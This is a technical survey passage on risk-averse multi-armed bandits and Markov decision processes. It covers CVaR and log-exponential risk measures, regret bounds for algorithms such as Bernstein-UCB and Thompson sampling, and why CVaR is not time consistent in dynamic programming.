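All the definitions so far use a risk measure to judge rewards. One can also judge rewards by their mean and apply the risk measure to the regret. Suppose a learner pulls R once, then stays with R if it paid and switches to S for good if it didn't. Over 1,000 rounds, counting only the gaps in mean reward, this learner has a 90% chance of no regret and a 10% chance of about 300. Its expected regret is 30, but its average regret over the worst tenth of runs is 300.

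Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study this kind of risk. Let R_K be the sum over K episodes of the gap in mean total reward between the best policy and the learner's. It varies with the data that the learner happens to see. It also varies with the MDP itself, which comes from a prior distribution over possible MDPs. Bongole and colleagues take the CVaR of R_K, its average over the worst fraction τ of cases, and look for the lowest value that a learner can achieve when the prior is the least favourable one:

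max over priors of (min over learners of CVaR_τ(R_K)).

The upper bound starts from an existing algorithm whose regret exceeds B with probability at most δ in any MDP. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most KH, so its CVaR is at most B + KHδ/τ. Setting δ = τ/(KH) makes the second term equal to 1. B depends on δ only through logarithms, so protecting against a rare tail increases the bound only slightly.

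Bongole and colleagues derive the lower bound from a three-state problem in which only the first action of each episode matters. One of A actions is slightly more likely to lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the learner doesn't know which. With three states, both bounds grow as H√(AK), apart from logarithmic factors. As τ shrinks, the upper bound grows as log(1/τ) and the lower bound as √(log(1/τ)). The paper does not close the gap between these rates.

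Christianson, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, apply CVaR to a ratio instead of a difference. An online algorithm has to make decisions without knowing what comes next. Its competitive ratio compares its cost with the lowest cost possible in hindsight, in the worst case over all inputs. If the algorithm makes random choices, the usual definition takes its expected cost. Christianson and colleagues take the CVaR of the cost, so the ratio becomes

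max over inputs I of CVaR_τ(cost of the algorithm on I) / (lowest possible cost on I),

where CVaR is now the average cost in the worst fraction τ of the algorithm's random choices.

In the ski-rental problem, for example, a skier can rent skis for 1 per unit of time or buy them for 1, without knowing how long the season will last. If she buys at time 1 and the season ends immediately, she pays 2 when she could have paid 1. No fixed buying time guarantees a better ratio than 2. Choosing the time at random lowers the expected ratio to about 1.58, but on an unlucky draw she may pay much more than the average. Christianson and colleagues find that the best CVaR ratio rises very quickly towards 2 as τ shrinks. In a related problem, where someone must sell an item while prices arrive one at a time, randomness stops helping once τ is 1/2 or less. The algorithm's own random choices are the only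 source of risk in this definition, so a sufficiently risk-averse algorithm may as well be deterministic.

### "Regret" in the risk quadrangle

The word "regret" has an unrelated meaning in the risk quadrangle, a framework by Rockafellar and Uryasev that links measures of risk, deviation, regret and error. There, a measure of regret V is a penalty on a random loss, with no learner and no best arm to compare with. (The letter V no longer stands for risk-adjusted value.) Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning*, give the relationship between regret and risk as

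ρ(L) = min over C of C + V(L − C).

One can think of C as a loss accepted now for certain, and of V(L − C) as the penalty on the remainder.

For CVaR, the penalty is V(L) = E[L⁺]/τ, which ignores gains and multiplies the average loss by 1/τ. The formula becomes

ρ(L) = min over C of C + E[(L − C)⁺]/τ.

Substituting L = −X and C = −b turns the right-hand side into minus the maximum over b of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ. That maximum is CVaR_τ(X) by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so the right-hand side equals −CVaR_τ(X), the CVaR of the loss.

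For log-exponential risk with β = 1, the penalty is V(L) = E[exp(L) − 1], which is the negative of expected utility under an exponential utility function. The quantity to minimise is

C + exp(−C) E[exp(L)] − 1.

The derivative of C + exp(−C) E[exp(L)] − 1 with respect to C is 1 − exp(−C) E[exp(L)], which is zero when C = log E[exp(L)]. At that value of C, the second term equals 1 and cancels the −1, so ρ(L) = log E[exp(L)]. For values of β other than 1, the same steps with the penalty E[exp(βL) − 1]/β give (1/β) log E[exp(βL)].

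Doubling L and C together doubles the expression for CVaR but not the exponential one, which is why only CVaR scales with the stakes.

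## How much regret must a bandit learner suffer under each measure?

A learner's risk regret depends on how many pulls it needs to recognise the arm with the best risk-adjusted value. Tail measures make this harder because most pulls reveal little about the tail. Let A be the number of arms and K the number of rounds, with all rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner ranks arms by their means, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(AK). For CVaR at level τ, Wang and colleagues prove that the rate is √(AK/τ) and that one algorithm achieves it up to logarithmic factors.

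### The lower bound for CVaR

The proof uses arms that pay 1 on success and 0 on failure. An ordinary arm fails with probability τ, so its worst fraction τ of outcomes is all failures and its CVaR is 0. A slightly better arm fails with probability τ − ε, so successes make up a share ε/τ of its worst fraction τ of outcomes and its CVaR is ε/τ. At τ = 0.05, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 4% raises the mean by 0.01 but the CVaR by 0.2.

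The learner can detect the better arm only by counting failures. Over N pulls, the two arms differ by about εN failures, while each count varies by about √(τN) by chance. The difference becomes detectable once N is around τ/ε², which is 500 pulls in the example. In terms of the CVaR gap Δ = ε/τ, this is 1/(τΔ²) pulls, whereas detecting a gap of the same size between two means takes at most about 1/Δ².

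To get a bound that applies to every learner, Wang and colleagues construct two problems. In problem 1, arm 1 fails with probability τ − ε and every other arm fails with probability τ. Of those other arms, the one that the learner pulls least often on average gets at most K/(A − 1) pulls. Problem 2 is identical except that this arm fails with probability τ − 2ε, which makes it the best arm.

In problem 1, every pull of an arm other than arm 1 costs ε/τ. In problem 2, every pull of arm 1 costs ε/τ. A learner that pulls arm 1 in at most half the rounds therefore loses at least Kε/(2τ) in problem 1, and one that pulls it in more than half loses at least that much in problem 2. To do well in both, the learner must behave differently in each, but only pulls of the neglected arm can tell it which problem it faces. The relative entropy between the two versions of that arm is at most 8ε²/τ per pull,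 or 8Kε²/((A − 1)τ) over the whole run. By a standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, if the total relative entropy is D, the probabilities of the two mistakes add up to at least e^(−D)/2. The two regrets therefore add up to at least

Kε/(4τ) × exp(−8Kε²/((A − 1)τ)).

Setting ε² = (A − 1)τ/(8K) makes the exponent −1. At least one of the regrets is half the sum or more, which gives

regret ≥ √((A − 1)K/τ)/(24e).

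For two arms at τ = 0.05, this is about 69 over a million rounds.

Wang and colleagues state the theorem for any K of at least √((A − 1)/(8τ)), but this condition is too weak. If (A − 1)/τ were a billion, the theorem would require a regret of about 51,000 within 11,181 rounds, which is impossible because a learner can lose at most 1 per round. The proof requires 2ε to be somewhat smaller than τ, which holds once K is at least (A − 1)/τ.

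### How Bernstein-UCB matches the bound

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, relies on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which writes CVaR as the maximum over targets b of b − E[(b − X)⁺]/τ. In each round, it does the following:

1. Count the number of pulls N of each arm so far.
2. For each arm and each target b, average the shortfalls below b over the rewards seen so far.
3. Subtract a bonus of √(2τ log(AK/δ)/N) + log(AK/δ)/N from this average, where δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.
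4. Put the reduced shortfall into the formula and find the b that gives the highest value.
5. Pull the arm whose highest value is largest.

Since the bonus doesn't depend on b, step 4 amounts to adding a fixed amount to the CVaR of the observed rewards:

index = observed CVaR + √(2 log(AK/δ)/(τN)) + log(AK/δ)/(τN).

The τ in the bonus comes from a bound on the variance of the shortfall. Let b* be the arm's τ-quantile, which is the best target. The shortfall (b* − X)⁺ is positive only when the reward falls below b*, which happens with probability at most τ. It never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most τ. Bernstein's inequality limits the error of an average to about √(2 × variance × log(1/δ)/N), plus a smaller term of order 1/N. The CVaR formula divides the average shortfall by τ, which turns the √τ in this error into 1/√τ.

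Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, would leave a factor of 1/τ. With two arms, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, an arm pulled 5,000 times gets a bonus of 0.40 from Bernstein's inequality and 0.76 from Hoeffding's.

The variance may be larger than τ at other targets, but this is not a problem because the index is a maximum over b. It is therefore at least the value at b*, which is very likely to be at least the arm's true CVaR. When this holds for the best arm, the pulled arm's index is also at least the best arm's true CVaR, because the learner pulls the arm with the highest index. The regret in that round is at most the amount by which the pulled arm's index exceeds its own true CVaR.

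This excess consists of the bonus and the estimation error, both roughly √(log(AK/δ)/(τN)). Adding up 1/√N over the first N pulls of an arm gives about 2√N. The total over all arms is largest when each gets K/A pulls, and then it is about 2√(AK). With L = log(AK/δ), Wang and colleagues' final bound is

regret ≤ 4L√(AK/τ) + 16AL²/τ.

The upper and lower bounds on regret grow at the same rate but differ in size. For two arms with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the upper bound exceeds K for roughly the first half-million rounds, so it is uninformative there. After a million rounds, the upper bound is about 717,000, while the lower bound is 69.

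### CVaR-UCB, Brown-UCB and MaRaB

Tamkin and colleagues proposed two other algorithms in 2019. One of them, CVaR-UCB, takes an arm's observed distribution and moves a probability of w = √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) from the lowest rewards to the highest possible reward. This is much like the shift in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound, but in the optimistic direction.

Suppose R has failed 100 times in 1,000 pulls. With δ = 0.05, w is 0.043, so the optimistic failure rate is 0.057 and the CVaR at τ = 0.2 rises from 0.5 to 0.71. In general, moving a probability of w can raise CVaR by up to w/τ, which leads to a regret bound with a factor of 1/τ instead of 1/√τ. Wang and colleagues note that CVaR-UCB may still do better in practice when τ isn't close to 0. The main term of the Bernstein bonus is smaller than w/τ only when τ is below about 1/4.

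Brown-UCB adds a bonus of √(5 log(3/δ)/(τN)) to the observed CVaR, and this bonus has the better dependence on τ. Its guarantee comes from Brown's inequality, which treats CVaR as the unsplit average of the rewards up to the quantile and therefore needs continuous rewards. One can then more or less apply Hoeffding's inequality to the lowest τN rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bonus doesn't guarantee optimism for arms like R, and that the extra 1/N term in their own bonus is necessary.

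This criticism of the bonus itself seems too harsh. When the bonus is 1 or more, the index can't be below the true CVaR, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the bonus is less than 1, τN must be more than 5 log(3/δ). Bernstein's inequality, with a variance of at most τ, then shows that the index falls below the true CVaR with probability less than δ. Brown's proof needs continuous rewards, but the algorithm should also work for R.

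An earlier algorithm, MaRaB, also scores each arm by its observed CVaR plus an exploration term. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2013) designed it in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* to limit the exploration of risky arms, with energy management as the intended application. Their theory covers MIN, the limit of MaRaB as τ approaches 0, which looks for the arm with the highest minimum reward. According to *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Galichet and colleagues aim for low ordinary regret and assume that the arm with the best mean is also the best by the risk measure. That assumption rules out choices like S against R at τ = 0.05, where CVaR and the mean favour different arms.

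### Logarithmic regret for a fixed set of arms

The √K lower bound uses arms that become harder to tell apart as K grows. When the arms stay the same and one is clearly best, regret can grow as slowly as log K. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, give the lowest achievable rate. For an inferior arm with distribution P, let D be the smallest relative entropy D(P‖Q) over all permitted distributions Q whose CVaR is at least that of the best arm. A learner that does reasonably well on every problem must, in the long run, pull the inferior arm at least log(K)/D times. ("Reasonably well" means that regret grows more slowly than any positive power of K.)

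R would have to fail 8% of the time instead of 10% to match the sure 0.6 from S at τ = 0.2. The relative entropy between these two failure rates is only 0.0025, so the learner must pull R about 395 log K times. Each pull adds 0.1 to the regret, which totals about 39 log K, or roughly 360 over 10,000 rounds. A risk-neutral learner that compares a sure 0.6 with a fair coin toss for 1 also has a gap of 0.1, but it needs to toss the coin only about 49 log K times.

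At τ = 0.05 the choice between S and R is easier, even though the learner is more cautious. R would have to fail only 2% of the time to match S, and the learner can rule this out after about 12 log K pulls of R, with a regret of 7 log K. The worst-case bound grows as τ shrinks because it covers arms whose failures are about as rare as τ, and R fails more often than that.

According to Baudry and colleagues, UCB algorithms such as CVaR-UCB guarantee a regret of order A log(K)/(τ²Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap, but nobody had shown that they match the lower bound. Baudry and colleagues match it with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible distribution for each arm at random and pulls the arm whose draw has the highest CVaR, whereas UCB algorithms give every arm an optimistic score.

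Their algorithm M-CVTS applies when each arm has a known, finite list of possible rewards. It starts by treating every assignment of probabilities to those rewards as equally plausible, then updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose R has failed once in ten pulls. At τ = 0.2, the learner draws a failure rate from the updated distribution and pulls R again if that rate is below 8%, which happens with probability 0.22. With the same proportion of failures, the probability is 0.18 after 100 pulls and about 0.01 after 1,000.

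B-CVTS needs only an upper limit on each arm's rewards, not the list of possible rewards. It adds this limit to the arm's past rewards as one extra observation, gives them all random weights that add up to 1, and calculates the CVaR of the weighted rewards. Because of the extra observation, the algorithm can still choose an arm with unlucky early results. Baudry and colleagues prove that the regret of both algorithms matches the lower bound to leading order, for M-CVTS when rewards come from a finite list and for B-CVTS when they are continuous and bounded.

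In a simulator of maize farming, where the arms were planting dates, Thompson sampling also beat CVaR-UCB and Cassel and colleagues' UCB algorithm. Baudry and colleagues blame the UCB algorithms' loose confidence bounds. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) tightens such bounds for CVaR and log-exponential risk by searching directly over the distributions compatible with the data. In its experiments, a UCB algorithm with the tighter CVaR bounds had lower regret than two other algorithms.

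### Thompson sampling for other measures

Random reweighting works with any risk measure. Chang and Tan proposed a general version in 2022 but could not prove that it matches the lower bound, because every new reward adds another random weight. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) solves this problem for rewards between 0 and 1 by sorting them into a fixed number of narrow bins. The weights within a bin add up to a single random weight, so the number of weights stops growing. Moving each reward to the edge of its bin hardly changes a continuous risk measure.

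The theorem covers CVaR, mean-variance, log-exponential risk and the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. Chang writes log-exponential risk with the sign that makes a reward-maximising learner seek risk, but the risk-averse version is also continuous. The theorem requires every arm to have a bounded probability density, which excludes S and R.

Each of Chang's experiments had two arms and 200 runs of 10,000 rounds. With CVaR at τ = 0.75, which is mildly cautious, the algorithm's regret stayed close to the lower bound. Risk-LCB, a confidence-bound algorithm from Tan and colleagues' survey, explored too much, which is consistent with its weaker guarantee of order (log K)². The first algorithm also had logarithmic regret with the Sharpe ratio and with an equal mix of CVaR and the Sharpe ratio.

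Chang also extends the theorem to unbounded rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Unbounded rewards have no maximum to add to the data, so the algorithm pulls each arm once and then reweights only the rewards it has observed. For CVaR, this extension appears to be wrong. Suppose the best arm's first reward is very low. Every reweighting of a single reward gives that same reward, so the arm's score can't change until the algorithm pulls it again. The other arm's score settles near its true CVaR, which is higher than that first reward. With positive probability, the algorithm never pulls the best arm again, so its expected regret grows linearly.

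This problem did not appear in the experiment with normally distributed rewards, because that experiment used the Sharpe ratio. A single positive reward has no spread and therefore an infinite Sharpe ratio, so the learner usually tries the arm again. With means of 1.5 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, regret approached the lower bound.

### Algorithms for log-exponential risk

*Generalized Risk-Aversion* describes Maillard's RA-UCB, an early algorithm for log-exponential risk, as a UCB algorithm based on relative entropy. Such algorithms typically score an arm by its value under the best distribution whose relative entropy from the observed data is below a threshold, such as log(t)/N in round t, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. Suppose R has failed 10 times in 100 pulls by round 1,000. The threshold is then 0.069, which allows a failure rate as low as 0.024. At β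 = 3, this gives R an index of 0.87, compared with an estimated value of 0.644.

Maillard proves a high-probability bound on RA-UCB's regret, which limits the rare high-regret runs that a bound on average regret would allow.

*Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes φ-LCB, which works for any continuous function f of an arm's mean loss and variance. With high probability, the estimated mean is off by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N)) and the estimated variance by at most five times as much. Let φ(z) be a limit on how much f can change when the mean and variance change by a total of z. Since lower losses are better, the algorithm pulls the arm with the lowest

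f(estimated mean, estimated variance) − φ(6√(log(1/δ)/(2N))).

If f has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that φ(z) = Lz, then with probability at least 1 − 4A/K the regret is at most the sum over inferior arms of

144L² log(K)/Δ + Δ,

where Δ is the arm's gap in f.

The paper applies this to its approximation of log-exponential risk, μ + (λ/2)μ² + (λ/2)σ². The slope in μ is 1 + λμ, and μ is at most 1, so L = 1 + λ. The factor 144L² is 2,304 at λ = 3 and 17,424 at λ = 10. Without the erroneous μ² term, L would be 1.5 and 5 respectively, making the bounds about seven and five times smaller.

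At λ = 10, the published formula wrongly ranks R above S, so φ-LCB eventually settles on R and has logarithmic regret under its own measure. Under the exact measure with β = 10, it then incurs a regret of 0.37 in almost every round.

### The price of caution

To estimate the exact measure, a learner can average exp(−βX) over its rewards, then take the logarithm and divide by −β. For rewards between 0 and 1, exp(−βX) lies between e^(−β) and 1. If its true average is m, a small error η in the estimate changes the risk-adjusted value by about η/(βm), and m can be as small as e^(−β). Combining this worst case with Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of up to about

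((e^β − 1)/β) × √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

The factor in front is close to 1 for small β, but it is 6.4 at β = 3 and about 2,200 at β = 10. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 pulls, the error bound is 0.014 for the mean, 0.09 for β = 3 and 30 for β = 10. The bound of 30 is useless because the value lies between 0 and 1. The same crude method gives CVaR at τ = 0.05 a factor of 1/τ = 20 and an error bound of 0.27.

As with CVaR, paying attention to the variance helps a great deal. If m is close to e^(−β), nearly all rewards are close to 1, so exp(−βX) hardly varies. For large N, the standard deviation of the estimated value is at most

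(e^(β/2) − e^(−β/2))/(2β√N),

which occurs when an arm pays 0 with probability 1/(1 + e^β) and 1 otherwise. A UCB algorithm with a Bernstein bonus for exp(−βX) would therefore have a regret that grows with β as e^(β/2)/β instead of e^β/β, once K is large enough.

No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. *Generalized Risk-Aversion* leaves lower bounds as an open problem, but Wang and colleagues' pair of problems provides one if the ordinary arms fail with probability e^(−β) instead of τ. Failures and successes then contribute about equally to the average of exp(−βX). Lowering the failure rate by ε raises an arm's value by at least ε(e^β − 1)/(2β), while the relative entropy between the two versions of the neglected arm is at most 8ε²e^β per pull. For β of at least 1 and K of at least Ae^β, the rest of the proof gives a lower bound of order

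((e^(β/2) − e^(−β/2))/β) × √(AK).

The worst-case noise in the estimates gives a common scale for comparing the measures:

| Objective | Largest standard deviation of the estimate after N pulls | Multiple of the mean's | Failure rate of the hardest arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5/√N | 1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 2/√N | 4 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 4.4/√N | 8.7 | 0.05 |
| Log-exponential, β = 3 | 0.71/√N | 1.4 | 0.047 |
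| Log-exponential, β = 10 | 7.4/√N | 15 | 0.000045 |

Worst-case regret is roughly proportional to the values in the third column. When τ is small, cutting it to a quarter roughly doubles the regret. Raising β from 10 to just under 12 also roughly doubles it. A β of about 8.6 gives about the same regret as τ = 0.05.

The hardest arms for CVaR at τ = 0.05 and for the log-exponential measure at β = 3 fail about equally often, but CVaR is much more sensitive to failures. As the failure rate rises from 0 to 5%, CVaR falls from 1 to 0, while the log-exponential value falls only from 1 to 0.78.

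At β = 10 the hardest arm fails about once in 22,000 pulls, so a learner with 1,000 rounds will probably never see it fail. R fails far more often, and the noise in its estimated value at β = 10 is about 0.3/√N, the same as in its estimated mean.

Log-exponential risk isn't positively homogeneous, so its estimation error doesn't grow in proportion to the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the largest standard deviation of the CVaR estimate doubles. For log-exponential risk with β fixed at 3, it rises from 0.71/√N to 3.3/√N, which is nearly five times as large.

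## Can a risk-averse plan be worked out step by step?

A Markov decision process with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Dynamic programming finds the best one without comparing them all, by working backwards. It first finds the best action in each state at the last step and records what that state is worth. It then moves back one step and treats those values as if they were rewards. For the mean, this gives the Bellman equation

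V_h(s) = max over actions a of E[r + V_{h+1}(s′)],

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step h, s′ is the next state, and V is zero after the last step. The example needs only 200 such expectations.

The method relies on a property that the mean has and CVaR lacks: the mean of the total reward equals the mean of its conditional means. A single number can therefore replace everything that follows a state without changing the overall mean.

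### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose a fair coin pays 1 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the learner chooses between a sure 0.4 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. She uses CVaR at τ = 0.5, the average over the worst half of outcomes.

At the start, the plan to take the sure reward pays 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 0.4. The plan to gamble pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. The worst half of its outcomes is split evenly between failures and successes, so its CVaR is 0.5 and it is the better plan. But if the coin lands tails and she applies the same measure to what remains, the worst half of the gamble now consists entirely of failures, so its CVaR is 0 and she takes the sure 0.4.

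A risk measure is time consistent if a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later point. CVaR does not have this property. A learner who reconsiders after the coin lands tails will take the sure reward whatever she planned, so her CVaR from the start is actually 0.4. Dynamic programming that scores each state by its CVaR leads to the same mistake.

The problem can arise even when there are no decisions to make. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) compares a sure payment of 1 with a position that pays 0, 2.5 or 10, using CVaR at τ = 0.01. Tomorrow one of two equally likely events will occur, and after either of them the position will have a CVaR of 1, the same as the sure payment. Today its CVaR is only 0.625. After the second event, the chance of a zero is 0.9%, so the worst 1% has to include some outcomes that pay 10. Today's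 worst 1% covers both events, so it includes outcomes that pay 2.5 after the first event instead of those that pay 10, which lowers the average.

### The log-exponential recursion

Log-exponential risk avoids these reversals. Let Z be the total reward after the current step. Exponentials turn sums into products, so

E[exp(−β(r + Z))] = E[exp(−βr) × E[exp(−βZ) | s′]].

If the learner acts optimally from s′ onwards, the inner expectation is exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′)). Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives

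V_h(s) = max over a of −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(r + V_{h+1}(s′)))].

This is the Bellman equation with the log-exponential value in place of the mean. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) uses the exponentials of the values instead of the values, which removes the logarithm and leaves an ordinary expectation at each step.

In the coin example, the average of exp(−βX) from the start is half its average after heads plus half its average after tails. The average after heads is the same for both plans, so whichever action is better after tails is also better from the start. The learner gambles if β is below about 0.82 and takes the sure reward if β is higher.

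| Measure | Judged from | Sure 0.4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the start | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Mean | the choice | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.5 | the start | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.5 | the choice | 0.4 | 0 |
| Log-exponential, β = 1 | the start | 0.656 | 0.643 |
| Log-exponential, β = 1 | the choice | 0.4 | 0.380 |

Many models complicate this by discounting rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Under log-exponential risk, multiplying rewards by γ affects choices in the same way as multiplying β by γ, so the learner has to use β at the first step, γβ at the second, γ²β at the third, and so on. The learner becomes less cautious over time, and the best action in a state depends on when the learner reaches it.

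If she uses the original β at every step, she can again plan one choice and then make another. Suppose β = 1 and rewards after tails come one step later, with γ = 0.8. At the start, the effective β for the choice is 0.8, so she plans to gamble. When she reaches the choice and uses β = 1, she takes the sure reward. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes changing β at each step, but prints the factor as γ^(−h) at step h. If h counts steps from the start, the exponent should be positive, because the printed version would make the learner more cautious with time.

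### Why consistency singles out one family

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that log-exponential risk is essentially the only measure of its kind without reversals. Their theorem covers risk measures that are monotone and translation invariant and assign zero risk to holding nothing. It has four further conditions:

- The risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome (law invariance).
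- Replacing the outcome by its value at any later time leaves the risk at the start unchanged (time consistency).
- A position that can lose money and can never gain any has positive risk (relevance).
- Every step brings new randomness, rich enough to produce any distribution.

A measure meets these conditions exactly when it is log-exponential risk for some β, including the mean at β = 0 and the worst case as β goes to infinity. Without convexity, β could also be negative, which describes a learner who seeks risk.

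The proof starts with a tiny fair bet that wins or loses ε. Some sure payment exactly compensates the learner for taking the bet, and there is a β at which log-exponential risk would require the same payment. By law invariance and time consistency, that payment also compensates her exactly whenever she faces such a bet later. A series of compensated bets therefore has zero risk under both measures, even if she uses the results to decide when to stop. She can give the total almost any bounded distribution by choosing a suitable stopping rule. For a reward with two possible values, for example, she keeps betting until her total is close to one of them. The two measures must therefore agree on any such distribution, up to an error that vanishes as ε shrinks.

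Adding positive homogeneity leaves only the mean, which ignores risk, and the worst case. These are therefore the only law-invariant measures that are both coherent and time consistent, so CVaR and EVaR are not time consistent at any τ strictly between 0 and 1. Kupper and Schachermayer mention a similar result by Freddy Delbaen for coherent measures in continuous time.

The original theorem assumes an infinite sequence of steps, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that it holds with only two. They also point out that law invariance requires two lotteries with the same odds to have the same risk, even if one is drawn today and the other tomorrow. If the measure may also depend on when uncertainty resolves, many coherent and time-consistent measures become possible, including CVaR reapplied at every step.

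Marthe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Markov decision processes without discounting. They consider a generous form of dynamic programming that stores the whole distribution of future reward in each state and picks the action whose distribution scores highest. They ask which measures this procedure optimises in every such process. Among continuous measures, the answer is only the mean and log-exponential risk, or measures that rank distributions in the same way. (The worst case isn't continuous in their sense, but it has a simple recursion of its own.)

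Their proof derives two requirements. If one distribution scores higher than another, mixing each with the same third distribution must not reverse the ranking, because the best action in one state can't depend on what happens in others. Adding the same constant to both must not reverse it either, because the best action can't depend on rewards already collected. The first requirement, together with continuity, leads to expected utility, and the second restricts the utility function to be linear or exponential. CVaR meets the second requirement but fails the first. In the coin example, the sure 0.4 beats the gamble, but mixing each half-and-half with a sure 1 reverses the ranking.

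Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For instance, the variance of a policy's total reward can be computed with a recursion that tracks the mean and the mean square together, but no such recursion finds the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

### Carrying the original target forward

A learner who wants the best CVaR from the start can still use dynamic programming if she remembers more than her current state. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show that the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with an extended state. The reduction is easiest to see from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which writes the best achievable CVaR as

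max over b of b − (1/τ) × min over policies of E[(b − X)⁺],

where X is the total reward. For a fixed target b, the learner has to minimise the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary expectation. All she needs to know about the past is the remaining target c, which is b minus the rewards so far. If W_h(s, c) is the lowest expected shortfall from state s with remaining target c, then

W_h(s, c) = min over a of E[W_{h+1}(s′, c − r)],

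and after the last step W is c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. The learner solves this equation for all targets and then picks the b with the highest value of b − W₁(s₁, b)/τ, where s₁ is the initial state.

In the coin example, suppose the coin has landed tails and the remaining target c is between 0.4 and 1. The sure reward leaves a shortfall of c − 0.4, while the gamble has an expected shortfall of c/2. The sure reward is better if c is below 0.8, and the gamble is better if c is above it. Working back to the start, the values are as follows:

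| Initial target b | Action after tails | Expected shortfall W₁ | b − W₁/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | sure 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | sure 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | either | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | gamble | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | gamble | 0.45 | 0.3 |

The best target is 1, with a value of 0.5. After tails the learner has collected nothing, so her remaining target is still 1. The gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the sure reward, so she gambles, as planned. With the target fixed, she is minimising an expectation, so she has no reason to change her mind.

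The remaining target, which the learner has to keep track of, is a continuous quantity. Even with a finite set of rewards, it can take as many values as there are possible totals. Marthe and colleagues say the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. Past rewards also affect the learner's choices. If she had started with a target of 1 and collected 0.3 before reaching the same choice, her remaining target would be 0.7, and she would take the sure reward.

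### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

The other way to keep CVaR is to change the objective. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* introduced what it calls Markov risk measures, which make it possible to build the risk measure into the Bellman equation itself. For CVaR, this gives

V_h(s) = max over a of CVaR_τ(r + V_{h+1}(s′)).

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) studies recursions of this kind for a family of measures that includes CVaR and log-exponential risk. For log-exponential risk, the recursive objective is the same as the static one, which applies the measure once to the total reward. The two generally differ for CVaR.

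Under the recursive objective, the choice after tails is worth 0.4, because the sure reward is worth more than the gamble. At the start, the learner faces 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, which is also worth 0.4. She plans to take the sure reward and does so, so the recursion is consistent. However, it values the plan to gamble at 0, even though that plan yields 1 three times out of four and has a static CVaR of 0.5.

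The difference between static and recursive CVaR can grow with the number of steps. Suppose a learner loses a prize of 1 only if ten fair coins in a row land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. At τ = 0.5, the static CVaR is 0.998. The recursive value is 0, because it counts only the worst half of the outcomes at each toss, which is tails, and ten tails lose the prize. Tossing all ten coins in a single step would make the recursive value 0.998 as well.

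The choice between static and recursive CVaR can also change which arm is best. For ten pulls of the earlier arms at τ = 0.2, the static CVaR is 7.58 for R and 6 for S. The recursive value is ten times the CVaR of one pull, which gives 5 for R and 6 for S. A learner would therefore choose R under the static objective and S under the recursive one.

Xu and colleagues say that recursive objectives tend to lead to more conservative actions, because the learner accounts for risk at every step and in every state. The example from Artzner and colleagues is an exception. The recursive value of the position is 1, because its CVaR will be 1 after either event, while its static CVaR is only 0.625.

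*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a third objective. It minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single period, rather than of the total, after the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. This suits an operator who wants to limit how often costly periods occur and how bad they are. But it treats a machine down for ten days in a row every hundred days the same as one down every tenth day, if the daily costs are equal.

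### An adversary with a limited budget

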